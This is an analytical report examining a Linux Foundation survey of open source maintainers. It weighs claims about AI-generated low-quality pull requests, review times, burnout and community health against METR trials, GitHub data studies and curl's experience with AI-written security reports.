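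Real projects differ from the model. They may have more than one maintainer, volunteers may do all their reviewing at the weekend, and many people deal with the easy pull requests first. The exact number of days therefore means little, but queues with irregular arrivals generally show the same sharp rise near full capacity.

AI also adds capacity. If it cut the time for every review by 40%, the reviewer in the example could handle 33 pull requests a week. Even with 24 arrivals a week, 50% more than at first, the average cycle would be less than a day. If AI saved that time on everything except slop, capacity would be about 28 a week and the average cycle about 1.9 days, slightly longer than the original 1.75. Most large-project maintainers say reviews now take longer, which suggests that real savings are smaller than 40%, that submissions have grown by much more than half, or that maintainers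 spend the saved time on something other than reviews.

### Can developers tell how much time AI saves?

The time savings in the survey are people's own estimates, and developers have misjudged AI's effect on their speed before. In the first half of 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

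In the trial, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers thought it took 80. If the survey's respondents underestimated their time with AI by the same ratio, the true saving on reviews would be about 11%, not 40%, and the 150 pull requests in the effort example would take 67 hours instead of 45. This calculation only illustrates how much the result depends on the respondents' estimates. The trial tested the AI tools of early 2025, which were far weaker than those of autumn 2026, and the developers were doing tasks on their own projects, not reviewing strangers' code.

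METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, although both confidence intervals included zero. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why these results are unreliable. More developers refused to take part than before because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others.

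Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they expected AI to help most with them. One avoided anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore probably underestimated the time saved, and METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before. So the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to how fast people work with AI now, but it is still a good reason to distrust estimates of time saved that nobody has checked by timing the work.

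METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), suggests further gains since then, though it compares two AI models and has no group working without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains an existing AI model. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

Timing has also become harder. Some developers in METR's second experiment struggled to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. Maintainers who estimate their review time have the same problem if they answer email while an AI tool reads a pull request. Even accurate timing would not be enough to test the 40% figure, because a maintainer can also save time by missing a fault. A fair trial would have reviewers judge pull requests with known faults,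 some with AI and some without, and would measure both how many faults they found and how long they took.

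## Is burnout the maintainers' top concern?

In the Linux Foundation's survey, 63% of maintainers of large projects named burnout as a concern and 60% named the quality of contributions, according to Rudra. The foundation could fairly list burnout first for this group, but chance alone would often produce a three-point lead in a group this small. Maintainers of smaller projects put code quality first.

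Rudra gives the percentages without the question's wording, the other options or the number of respondents. The two figures add up to 123%, so maintainers could name more than one concern, and at least 23% named both. If they ticked items on a list, someone mildly worried about burnout counts as much as someone about to quit, and a concern missing from the list could not rank first. Zorz describes code quality as the smaller projects' main worry about AI-assisted work. If the question covered only such work, burnout is the leading worry about AI, and maintainers may worry more about something the list left out, such as money.

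### How narrow the lead is

The 63% is for the large-project group, which was probably much smaller than the 111 respondents who estimated slop across projects of every size. If the group had 52 members, for example, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points either way, compared with about 9 points for 111.

In a group of 52, the published percentages would mean that 33 people named burnout and 31 named quality. If one person had named quality instead of burnout, the two concerns would have tied.

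Some people named both burnout and quality as concerns, so the margin of error on the 63% isn't the right test of burnout's lead. Only those who named just one of the two affect the lead. The table shows three possible sets of answers that all give 33 for burnout and 31 for quality. The last column gives the chance that burnout would lead by two or more if everyone who named just one concern had picked it by coin toss.

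| Named both | Burnout only | Quality only | Neither | Chance of such a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 25% |
| 20 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 42% |
| 12 | 21 | 19 | 0 | 44% |

Burnout's lead could easily be luck in every row, though only the individual answers can show which row is closest to the truth. Even with 111 respondents, about 70 would have named burnout and 67 quality. In the case most favourable to burnout, everyone who named quality also named burnout, and the lead comes from the three people who named only burnout. If those three had each been equally likely to name only burnout or only quality, all three would have named burnout one time in eight. It is safer to say that about six in ten named each concern.

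The difference between large and smaller projects may also be slight. Suppose 67 maintainers of smaller projects answered, and 40 named quality and 39 named burnout. Quality would come first, but 58% would have named burnout, almost as many as on large projects. Hilary Carter writes in her Linux Foundation post that burnout "has displaced" code quality as the primary concern on large projects. That describes a change over time, but the survey has no earlier ranking for comparison.

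### What burnout means

The World Health Organization (WHO) describes burnout as a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress that a person has not managed successfully. Its three parts are exhaustion, growing distance from the job or cynicism about it, and a feeling of being ineffective. A maintainer who is tired for a week after a big release doesn't fit this description. The WHO classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the term only to work. It is therefore unclear whether the term covers unpaid maintainers, although someone who answers strangers' requests every evening has duties much like those of a job.

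Researchers often measure burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. People rate how often they have certain feelings about their work, from never to every day. The version for general occupations has 16 statements and gives separate scores for exhaustion, cynicism and professional efficacy, so researchers can distinguish a person who is worn out but still cares from one who has stopped caring.

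A shorter set of questions can cover similar topics. DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, used four in its 2025 study of AI-assisted development and lists them in *Survey Questions*. It asked people to what extent, in the last three months, they had felt burned out from their work, felt indifferent or cynical towards it, felt ineffective, and found that their feelings about work harmed the rest of their lives.

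The Linux Foundation's 63% figure measures concern about burnout, which can be much more or much less common than burnout itself. If one of a project's five maintainers is exhausted, all five may name burnout as a concern, because the other four worry about their colleague or about inheriting the work. Concern would then be at 100% and burnout at 20%. The figure could also be too low, because people who burned out and left may no longer answer surveys for maintainers. So the 63% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many are burned out.

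Some coverage reported this worry as fact. Goodtech wrote that maintainers are wearing themselves out ("s'épuisent") over the volume of slop. Many may well be, but the survey's ranking of concerns can't establish that.

### Is slop the cause?

A single survey can't confirm the Linux Foundation's claim that slop is "driving" burnout to the top of maintainers' concerns on large projects. The foundation also supports the claim with the slop figure for all projects, although the burnout ranking comes only from large ones.

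Some maintainers blame slop for burnout. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026) writes that a "slop tsunami" is burning out the maintainers of popular projects. Wiles uses AI enthusiastically and thinks most people who send slop are trying to help, so general hostility to AI doesn't explain the complaint. But the post's evidence is a GitHub chart of growth in activity on the site, which measures neither slop nor burnout.

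The individual survey answers would allow a better test. If slop causes the worry, maintainers of large projects who estimated more slop should have named burnout more often. With 52 people, though, only a very large effect would stand out. If 75% of the half with the higher estimates named burnout and 50% of the other half did, the 95% margin of error on that 25-point gap would be about 25 points. Even a clear pattern could mean that burnout raises the estimates, because an exhausted maintainer has less patience and may call more pull requests slop.

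Maintainers also had reasons to burn out before they received any AI-written code. Miranda Heath, a psychologist and PhD student at the University of Edinburgh, studied these reasons by reviewing academic research, analysing 57 texts from the open source community and talking to seven developers, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*. In an article for the Open Source Pledge, she describes a developer whose project gradually stops being a joy and becomes stressful. One of the irritations is a pull request from someone who used AI to produce it and doesn't understand the code. After months of such irritations, the developer feels "profoundly unseen" and wonders whether to give up.

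Heath calls the problem structural. Her research can identify likely causes, but seven conversations are too few to show how common each one is. The software company Sentry, which funded the study through the Open Source Pledge, a campaign for companies to pay maintainers, already favoured payment as a remedy. Lack of money is a common complaint elsewhere too. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning that coding tools add review work while many projects lack reliable funding for maintenance.

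A project's success puts more demands on its maintainers. In the OpenJS Foundation conversation *Burnout Is Real for Open Source Maintainers*, John-David Dalton, who created the widely used JavaScript library Lodash, talks about the pressures of maintaining software that people use across the world and about stepping back from it. Security work also grows with popularity, and it can't always wait until a volunteer has free time. At curl, good security reports kept increasing after the AI slop stopped, and someone still has to investigate each one and fix the flaw.

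Maintainers who want to stop may have nobody to replace them. Dawn (2026) writes in *Fixing the leadership gap threatening open source projects* that leaders are burning out or retiring while too few newcomers have the skills or the opportunity to take over. Dawn partly blames projects where the same people lead year after year. Ildiko Vancsa of the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open source infrastructure software, has pointed to employers. She discussed burnout with TFiR at a 2025 summit in Denver, and the channel reported that tech layoffs and rising expectations of AI were making it worse. If a company lays off a programmer who spent part of the week on an open source project, the remaining maintainers take on that work regardless of pull request quality.

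These causes don't all affect large projects most. Isolation should be worst for someone who maintains a library alone, and lack of pay isn't limited to large projects. If those two causes explained most of the worry, burnout might have ranked first on small projects. It ranked first on large ones, which is modest evidence for causes that grow with a project's popularity, such as user demands, security reports and slop, but a few different answers could have reversed either ranking.

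### Where the usual figures come from

Three figures recur in discussions of the subject: 60% of maintainers are unpaid, 60% have considered quitting, and 44% cite burnout. Stormy's Corner's *Is AI killing open source software* lists them one after another. The blog post *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* takes 60% figures from Heath's report, but they come from earlier surveys, since her seven conversations couldn't have produced them.

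The share of unpaid maintainers matches the 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to look after software its customers relied on. The 44% most likely comes from *Maintainer burnout is real*, an undated blog post by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. The post most likely presents the results of a 2023 survey by Tidelift, which Sonar later bought. It reports that 22% of maintainers had quit maintaining one of their projects and another 36% had considered it. People may have rounded the total, 58%, to 60%, though the 60% could also come from Tidelift's later survey.

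"Considered quitting" is a loose summary of this result, because more than a third of the 58% had actually quit. It also makes the result sound too drastic, because the question was about quitting one project. A programmer who maintained ten small libraries and dropped the least interesting one would count.

The 44% is the share who gave burnout as a reason for quitting or thinking about it. It came third, behind competing priorities in life and work (54%) and loss of interest (51%). Another 38% cited not being paid enough to make the work worthwhile, up from 32% in the previous survey. If only the people who had quit or considered quitting gave reasons, the 44% corresponds to about 26% of all maintainers (0.44 × 0.58). The difference between 44% and 63% doesn't show that burnout rose, because the first figure covers reasons for leaving and the second covers concerns, in different groups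 of people.

If the 2023 date is right, the answers came from a time when AI-written pull requests were still rare. McQuaid (2018) had already called burnout "a big problem" for maintainers in *Open Source Maintainers Owe You Nothing*. McQuaid had by then spent eight years maintaining Homebrew, a program for installing other software, and argued that maintainers could avoid burnout by realising that they have no obligations to anyone, including their users. Burnout was therefore a problem before slop, though slop may have made it more common since.

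Programmers in general also seem to be struggling this year. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that respondents to its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) were less happy at work than those the year before. Of the 18,876 who answered a question about work, 33% were not happy, 45% were complacent and 22% were happy. Job satisfaction isn't the same as burnout, since a bored programmer can be unhappy without being exhausted. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) say they summed up their first survey of technology workers, a year earlier, as "burned out, but optimistic". In their 2026 survey, about half of respondents felt AI had made them more capable, while the other half felt less sure of their value.

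None of these results is comparable with the 63%, but the fall in job satisfaction matters for the argument about slop. Most employed programmers don't spend their days reviewing pull requests from strangers. If they are growing unhappier too, some of the maintainers' worry may come from pressures across the industry, particularly as many maintainers also have programming jobs. AI could still be one of those pressures, for instance by making reviews at work take longer or making programmers fear losing their jobs.

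### Godot and Jazzband

Rémi Verschelde of Godot wrote in February 2026 that slop pull requests were draining and demoralising for its maintainers, and that he didn't know how long they could keep up. Besides taking time, these pull requests make maintainers doubt every newcomer's work, which is unpleasant for people who used to enjoy helping beginners. Explaining a mistake can be worth an hour if the beginner learns from it and submits something better, but the hour achieves much less when the sender only passes the explanation on to an AI tool. Because the queue keeps growing, a maintainer can review code all evening and still end up further behind.

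Verschelde's public complaint resembles all three parts of the World Health Organization's description of burnout, though it isn't a diagnosis and he was speaking as one maintainer of a very popular project. Godot continued, and he asked for more funding so that the project could pay more maintainers to deal with slop on top of their other work. The shortage of paid maintainers made the slop harder to bear, but it would have been a problem for Godot even without the slop.

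Jannis Leidel closed Jazzband, a cooperative of Python projects, partly because of unwanted submissions. His reason, that AI-generated spam had made its open model untenable, was partly a judgement about safety, since the model relied on most people who turned up being well-meaning and competent. Even a founder with plenty of energy might have closed it for the same reason.

But Leidel had also run Jazzband's administration largely alone for years, and his attempts to share the job had not lasted. With several administrators, the cooperative might have been able to replace open membership with a system for vetting newcomers, but as things stood, any new safeguard would have added to Leidel's already excessive workload.

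## Do other studies of AI contributions agree with the survey?

GitHub publicly records who sent each pull request, when, and whether a maintainer merged it, so researchers can check parts of the Linux Foundation's survey without relying on anyone's memory. These records support the survey's finding that projects receive more pull requests than before, but they don't confirm that a quarter of those pull requests are slop. At curl, the workload kept growing after the slop had almost disappeared.

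### More pull requests, fewer of them merged

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), Afroz, Miller and colleagues followed 294 popular GitHub projects from January 2023 to December 2025. (A DDoS attack floods a server with requests until it can't answer real users.) Each project had at least 5,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, and at least 100 contributions a year. After removing accounts marked as bots, the researchers had 1.22 million pull requests and 822,000 issues from about 357,000 people.

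The study compared the actual figures for 2025 with a forecast, because it had no group of projects without AI for comparison. The forecast came from a statistical model, called a Bayesian structural time series, fitted to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024.

| Who sent the pull requests | Number per week, against the forecast | Share merged, against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.8% higher (about 520 more) | 1.1% lower |
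| People who contributed more than once | 6.9% higher (about 497 more) | 3.5% lower |
| One-time contributors | 5.8% higher (about 25 more) | 18.2% lower |

Nearly all the extra pull requests in 2025 came from people who contributed to the same project more than once. These repeat contributors include anyone who sent two low-quality AI-generated pull requests, but also paid staff who may have written more code with AI's help. Kibana, the company Elastic's program for charting data, averaged 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025, an increase of 181. All 294 projects together received about 520 more a week than forecast.

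Even a 6.8% rise can matter to a maintainer who is already busy. In the earlier example of a reviewer who can handle 20 pull requests a week and receives 16, it would lengthen the average review cycle from 1.75 days to 2.4.

The merge rates also allow a rough check on the survey's slop estimate. Suppose maintainers merge a constant share of ordinary pull requests and no slop. If slop had gone from nothing to a quarter of the queue, the merge rate would have fallen by a quarter. By this reasoning, the actual declines mean new slop was about 1% of all pull requests in 2025 and 18% of those from one-time contributors.

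The 1% fall in the overall merge rate is probably an underestimate. Repeat contributors sent about 94% of the pull requests and their merge rate fell by 3.5%, so the overall rate should have fallen by more than 3%. The figures may be inconsistent because the researchers forecast each series separately. However, even a 4% fall would be far below 25%.

Several things could explain the difference. Slop may have grown a lot between 2025 and when people answered the survey. Some of it may have replaced careless pull requests that people used to write by hand, which would leave the merge rate unchanged. AI may also have helped good contributors get more of their work accepted. Or respondents may have overestimated, especially if they were thinking of pull requests from strangers, for which 18% is much closer to their figure.

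Afroz and colleagues couldn't see which pull requests involved AI, and GitHub was growing, so AI may not explain the whole change. They tested their method by treating January 2024 as the date of the change, when there should have been little effect. They found no false effect for pull requests but found one for issues, so their results on issues are less reliable.

Subject to that caution, projects received about 431 fewer issues a week in 2025 than forecast. This fits Neil's impression that people now send pull requests where they would once have reported a fault. Maintainers also resolved a smaller share of issues, 3.4% below the forecast. The drop was steepest at the end of 2025, perhaps only because maintainers hadn't got to the newest issues when the researchers collected the data. The share of issues resolved is the study's closest measure of maintainers' own activity, since the study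 has no figures on review times or hours worked.

The researchers read maintainers' own accounts in 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 discussions on a mailing list for open source mentors. They sorted 205 passages into themes. Of these, 77 were about the volume of submissions and 19 were about exhaustion and wellbeing. One mentor used to enjoy reviewing beginners' mistakes but now felt they were "doing free work for robots to validate their code". The researchers had searched for posts about AI contributions, so the counts can't show how common either complaint is among maintainers in general.

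They also interviewed 11 maintainers, recruited through their own contacts and by referral, about how projects were responding. They drew up 11 remedies from these interviews, and 229 open source practitioners rated how likely they were to adopt each one. This second survey is useful for choosing remedies, but it doesn't test the Linux Foundation's figures on burnout or longer reviews, because it covered neither.

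### The pull requests that maintainers call slop

Vanderose counted slop directly, relying on maintainers' own judgments of what qualified. Some maintainers rename or label a bad pull request before closing it, so the study searched pull request titles and labels in 10,000 popular, well-established projects for terms such as "slop", "ai junk" and "ai spam". The search found 1,959 pull requests, and a manual check removed 173 that matched for other reasons, such as "slop" having an unrelated meaning in a project. That left 1,786.

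The first of these dates from July 2024. Maintainers flagged 13 pull requests from September 2025, 62 from January 2026 and 342 from May. May was the peak, but the count was still 327 in June and 335 in July, when the data end, so it looks more like a plateau than the start of a decline. Some of the growth may reflect the popularity of the term "AI slop", since a maintainer who had never heard it in 2024 wouldn't have used it as a label.

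The median flagged pull request was small, with one commit (a saved set of changes), two files touched and 37 lines changed. Of the flagged pull requests, 94% added more lines than they deleted. A 2014 study of 166,884 ordinary pull requests found the same medians for commits and files, so maintainers can't recognise slop by its size. Two thirds of the flagged pull requests also linked to an issue, so they at least appeared to answer somebody's request.

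Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%, while the projects in the 2014 study merged about 85% of theirs. Another 27 were still open. Half of those closed without being merged were closed within about six and a half hours, but the average was 3.25 days because a few stayed open much longer. The median pull request received one comment.

So flagged slop doesn't directly lengthen the average review cycle, because closing a quarter of the queue within hours would shorten the average. Slop can still delay other pull requests, because a maintainer who spends the evening closing it has less time for them. The figure of six and a half hours is for the review cycle, and the study didn't measure review effort.

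The flagged pull requests may also be the easy cases. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes slop as superficially competent, easy to mass-produce, and much quicker to make than to check. A maintainer who spends an hour on a polished but useless change, then politely declines it, probably won't rename it "slop", so a search for the word would miss it.

Maintainers gave many reasons for their decisions. They said that 141 of the pull requests broke the project's rules on AI, 122 made no sense and 117 looked AI-generated. According to Vanderose's abstract, most had no stated reason, but the study's table lists 439 pull requests without one, about a quarter of the total. Two projects account for 339 of them.

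Those two projects also received 42% of all the flagged pull requests. Transformers, an AI library from the company Hugging Face, had 454, and Click, a library for building command-line programs in Python, had 291. Maintainers flagged slop in only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and half of those had four cases or fewer. This unevenness fits the survey's finding that some projects get far more slop than others, but labelling habits could produce the same pattern. The count misses slop in projects that close such pull requests without labelling them.

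Vanderose found 1,786 pieces of slop in 10,000 projects over two years, a count much too small to test the survey's figure of 25%. The 294 projects that Afroz and colleagues studied received about 8,200 pull requests a week in 2025, or 425,000 over the year. If a quarter had been slop, those projects alone would have received more than 100,000 pieces of it that year. The survey's figure may well be too high for such projects, but maintainers also gain little by labelling a pull request before closing it, and Vanderose treats the count as a lower limit.

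### Little visible AI in the finished code

RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* examines the commits accepted into 15 widely used projects, five each with small, medium and large numbers of contributors. The projects added about 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026. Only dozens of these, less than 1%, had a marker showing that AI wrote or helped write them.

The result is compatible with a survey in which a quarter of incoming pull requests were slop, because commits include only what maintainers accept after review. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests and 31 of them are slop. If its maintainers merge 0.6% of the slop, as in Vanderose's data, and 85% of the rest, then slop makes up about 0.3% of what they merge. The code would look almost free of slop even though the maintainers had dealt with it every day. RedMonk likewise says that AI slop hasn't overrun these projects,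 but apparently only because maintainers don't commit it.

RedMonk counted AI-written code of any quality, but could count only what somebody had disclosed. Some coding tools add a line naming the AI as co-author to each commit, and an autonomous agent may have its own account. Code has no such marker if a programmer deletes that line or copies the code from a chatbot, and the marker can also be lost when a project combines several commits into one before merging.

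The count gives a minimum for the true share of AI code but no maximum, because it's unclear how many people leave the marker in. For example, if 72 of the 24,000 commits had a marker, the marked share would be 0.3%. The true share would then be about 2% if one in seven AI-assisted commits carried a marker, which is close to the disclosure rate among Vanderose's slop pull requests, or 15% if only one in fifty did.

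The sample has other limits. RedMonk favoured projects written in C, an older programming language common in operating systems, whereas Transformers and Click are written in Python. Almost half of the 15 projects had no marked commits, and two projects had 73% of the marked commits. RedMonk found little difference between projects of different sizes, but the small ones made fewer than 1,000 commits between them, so the comparison is weak.

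### What happened at curl

The data transfer tool curl began offering a bug bounty for security flaws in April 2019, and by 2025 many of the reports were AI-written slop. A talk by Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, includes a typical report, which blamed a function that didn't exist and described a crash that didn't happen, with invented output from a debugging tool as proof. The slides mention the burnout of having to say "This isn't real" many times a day.

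According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Stenberg called the bad ones "terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), and curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January. The project also left HackerOne, the website that received its reports, but returned in March because GitHub had not handled them well enough.

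In his *Daniel's week* email of April 18, 2026, Stenberg wrote that the slop had given way to "a massive load of good reports", one every 20 hours on average. A good report did not necessarily identify a vulnerability. In his April 11 email, Stenberg wrote that only one of the seven reports from an earlier week that month turned out to be a vulnerability, while others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

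A good report can take more work than a bad one, which a maintainer can close after spotting an invented function. For a good report, someone has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the fault entered the code and prepare a public warning. Stenberg says assessing each report takes hours to days. If each took two to eight hours, the range Axios gave for bug reports in general, a report arriving every 20 hours would mean 17 to 67 hours of work a week.

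By late May, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg writes that he normally works 50 hours a week on curl but was now working more than ever. For the first time, his wife had raised concerns about his hours. He also worried about his teammates and said that a growing list of possible security flaws takes a mental toll.

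People often advised curl's Stenberg to ignore the AI reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) answered on 22 October that most of them were accurate, so ignoring them would leave real flaws in a program that billions of devices use. Refusing to register minor flaws wouldn't help much either, because CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, has an appeals process, and somebody else would register any genuine flaw that curl turned down.

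The pressure on curl's maintainers rose again in October 2026. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 24 describes about ten new reports a day over several days. At two to eight hours per report, a week at that rate would take 140 to 560 hours. On October 26, curl began handling reports of low and medium severity in public so that more people could help assess them. In the announcement, archived in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, he wrote that all the key maintainers felt strained and overloaded. He expected public handling to spread the work over more people, but not to reduce the work per report.

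In the latest case, curl asked for a scan, and on 5 November a service run by the AI company Anthropic sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdict.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix proposed in the wrong finding would have created the flaw that the finding described. But 41 of the 45 findings pointed to real problems, so almost none were slop in the sense of being invented. The maintainers still needed days to assess them, and eleven of the bugs remained unfixed on 18 November. Many were theoretical faults that no user had run into. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

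Between January and October 2026, the share of slop in curl's security reports fell sharply, but its maintainers' workload grew. If the Linux Foundation had asked them only about slop, their answers would have shown a great improvement. The share of slop is therefore a poor measure of review burden once most submissions are accurate.

### How the results compare with the survey

| Source | What it counted | Which projects | When | Compared with the survey |
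|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afroz and colleagues | Pull requests and the share merged | 294 popular projects | January 2023 to December 2025 | Supports the growth in contributions; qualifies the 25%, because merge rates fell only slightly |
| Vanderose | Pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop | 10,000 popular projects, 76 with slop | July 2024 to July 2026 | Supports a rise in slop; too incomplete to test the 25% |
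| RedMonk | Commits with an AI marker | 15 widely used projects | January to June 2026 | Qualifies it: a queue can contain much slop while the code contains little |
| Stenberg | Security reports | curl | 2025 to November 2026 | Supports the complaint of overload; contradicts the idea that slop is always its main cause |

None of these sources tests the survey's main finding, that maintainers of large projects get the most slop. Afroz and colleagues and Vanderose chose popular projects, so they have few small ones to compare. None of them timed reviewers at work, either. The best independent evidence that reviews take longer is Chen and Stratton's study of company records, but it covers paid programmers, not open source maintainers.

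### Have better models improved what people send?

The evidence is strong for security reports. Curl could have stopped receiving slop because it stopped paying for reports, but other projects saw the same change at about the same time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said in remarks quoted by Willison (2026) on 3 April that "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". He said the kernel had received obviously wrong reports before then and was now getting real ones.

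Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others had noticed this too. People from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python, Django and Wireshark, said yes, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed nothing had less reason to reply. Still, one project's decision about payments can't easily explain a change in so many projects within weeks. When asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, under the username bagder, replied that it had changed nothing and that "the tooling changed".

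In October, Stenberg wrote that slop had been practically gone since spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. Many came with a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce. Like human reporters, the AI tools still struggled to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. They also wrote hundreds of lines where a paragraph would have been enough.

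Better tools also lead to duplicate reports, because many people running similar models on the same code find the same faults. *New problem*, in the trade publication etn.se, reports that maintainers can receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row. Each report may be correct, but maintainers learn nothing new after the first and still have to check that the others describe the same flaw.

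The evidence on pull requests is much less encouraging. Vanderose's count of flagged slop was almost level from May to July 2026, months after security reports had improved. In late October, Stenberg said that pull requests made with AI had risen steeply over the previous month or so, and that their quality was "not always top notch". Some contributors pasted in long AI-written explanations, and he suspected they didn't understand the changes they were sending. Curl responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI.

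One likely reason for the difference is that an AI tool can often test a security flaw by running the program and seeing whether the attack works. It can also test a pull request, but the project may not want a change even if it works. In Vanderose's data, maintainers rejected 64 pull requests because the fix was wrong and 42 because the program wouldn't build, and better models should reduce those numbers. Maintainers also rejected 92 because the change was pointless and 76 because it duplicated another open pull request. A better model could notice some of these problems, but only if the person using it wanted to check for them before submitting.

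## Does faster development harm community health?

Faster development harms a project's community when the people who save time leave the extra reviewing and mentoring to others. Contributors could avoid this by spending some of the time they save helping maintainers. The survey contains signs of both, but its published percentages don't show whether the people who save time also have more work.

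In a Linux Foundation post of 26 October 2026, Hilary Carter describes the problem as balancing development speed with community health. She writes that open source communities adapted to the web, mobile devices and cloud computing, but generative AI is different because it directly affects how these communities work. She calls it "neither a crisis nor a panacea". In her view, the results depend on a project's size, its governance, and whether and how its members reinvest the hours they save.

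Brian Proffitt takes a similar view in his foreword to the report, rejecting both the utopian and apocalyptic accounts he finds in the media and calling the survey "a measured look" at the situation. Carter heads the unit that ran the survey and Proffitt works for its sponsor, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A moderate verdict can also hide a serious problem. If AI saves a hundred contributors an hour each but causes one maintainer to quit, the average effect is positive, but the project may not survive the loss.

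Project size has the most support of Carter's three conditions, since maintainers of large projects reported more slop and longer reviews. The evidence on governance is weaker because only about 40 respondents' projects formally permit AI and about as many have no plans for a policy. A gap of up to about 22 percentage points between two random groups of that size could be due to chance. On reinvestment, respondents reported how they use the time they save, but the published percentages don't link those uses to the state of their projects.

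### What the survey can measure

Velocity here means how quickly a project turns ideas into finished changes. The survey's closest items are estimates of time saved and reports of growing contributions. Neither measures the number of finished changes, and a project that receives twice as many pull requests may still merge the same number.

Community health is a project's ability to keep its maintainers, bring in newcomers and sustain trust among them. The survey includes at least one item on each of these.

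| Part of community health | Survey item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping maintainers | Concern about burnout | 63% of maintainers on large projects |
| Bringing in newcomers | AI makes contributing easier | 71% of maintainers agree |
| Bringing in newcomers | How much mentoring newcomers need | More maintainers say "extra" than "less" |
| Sustaining trust | AI has improved trust in the community | 13% of maintainers say it has, 53% say it hasn't |

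All of these are opinions. A direct measure would be the number of maintainers who left last year, or the share of newcomers still contributing twelve months after their first pull request.

The 53% of maintainers who said trust hasn't improved could include both those who saw it fall and those who saw no change, including any whose communities already had high trust. Goodtech reports the figure under a heading about a "loss of trust" ("perte de confiance"), which it can't establish. Zorz's statement that AI "hasn't done anything for trust" is closer. Still, if 111 maintainers answered, as with the slop estimate, about 59 saw no improvement and 14 saw one. Chance alone wouldn't produce a gap that large, so the survey is good evidence that few maintainers think AI has brought their community closer together.

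The results on newcomers seem to conflict, since AI makes it easier to contribute and yet newcomers need more help. One explanation is that AI has changed who contributes. Someone who would once have given up on installing the project's tools can now open a pull request, but then needs a maintainer to explain things that earlier newcomers had to know before they got that far. In that case, AI hasn't made anyone less capable, but maintainers still have to do the extra mentoring, as Zorz points out, on top of a longer queue. Zorz gives no percentages for the mentoring question, so the difference between the two answers could be small.

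### Who saves the time, and who does the work?

A simple example suggests that a project can develop faster without damaging its community. Suppose 100 contributors each save two hours a month on writing code, while five maintainers each spend four extra hours on reviews. The contributors gain 200 hours and the maintainers lose 20, so the project saves 180 hours overall.

The contributors could make up for the maintainers' loss. If an hour of their help, such as testing other people's pull requests or answering newcomers' questions, saves a maintainer half an hour, the contributors would need to give 40 of their 200 hours, or 24 minutes each per month.

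But nobody has to spend those 24 minutes helping. Contributors who do get only a small part of the benefit, though they would get all the credit for using the time on another pull request. People who send slop to a project once and never return won't help at all. Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on someone other than the person who causes it. The pessimistic case rests on this difference in incentives, and it can be right even if AI saves far more time than it takes up.

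Goodtech makes the optimistic case that developers are reinvesting their gains "massively" in the health of their projects. Of the respondents, 66% use the saved time to reduce technical debt (future work created by quick or outdated solutions in the code), 63% to build new features and 58% to learn. The percentages add up to 187%, so people could choose several uses. They don't measure how much time goes to each use, so someone who spends ten minutes a month on technical debt counts as much as someone who spends ten hours.

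None of these three uses is reviewing or mentoring. Reducing technical debt helps maintainers in the long run because cleaner code is easier to maintain. But in the short run it often means refactoring, and few of the reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed would accept refactoring from AI without further explanation. New features also need review, and then maintenance for as long as the project keeps them. Learning may help the most if it turns contributors into future maintainers, but people can also spend the time learning things unrelated to the project.

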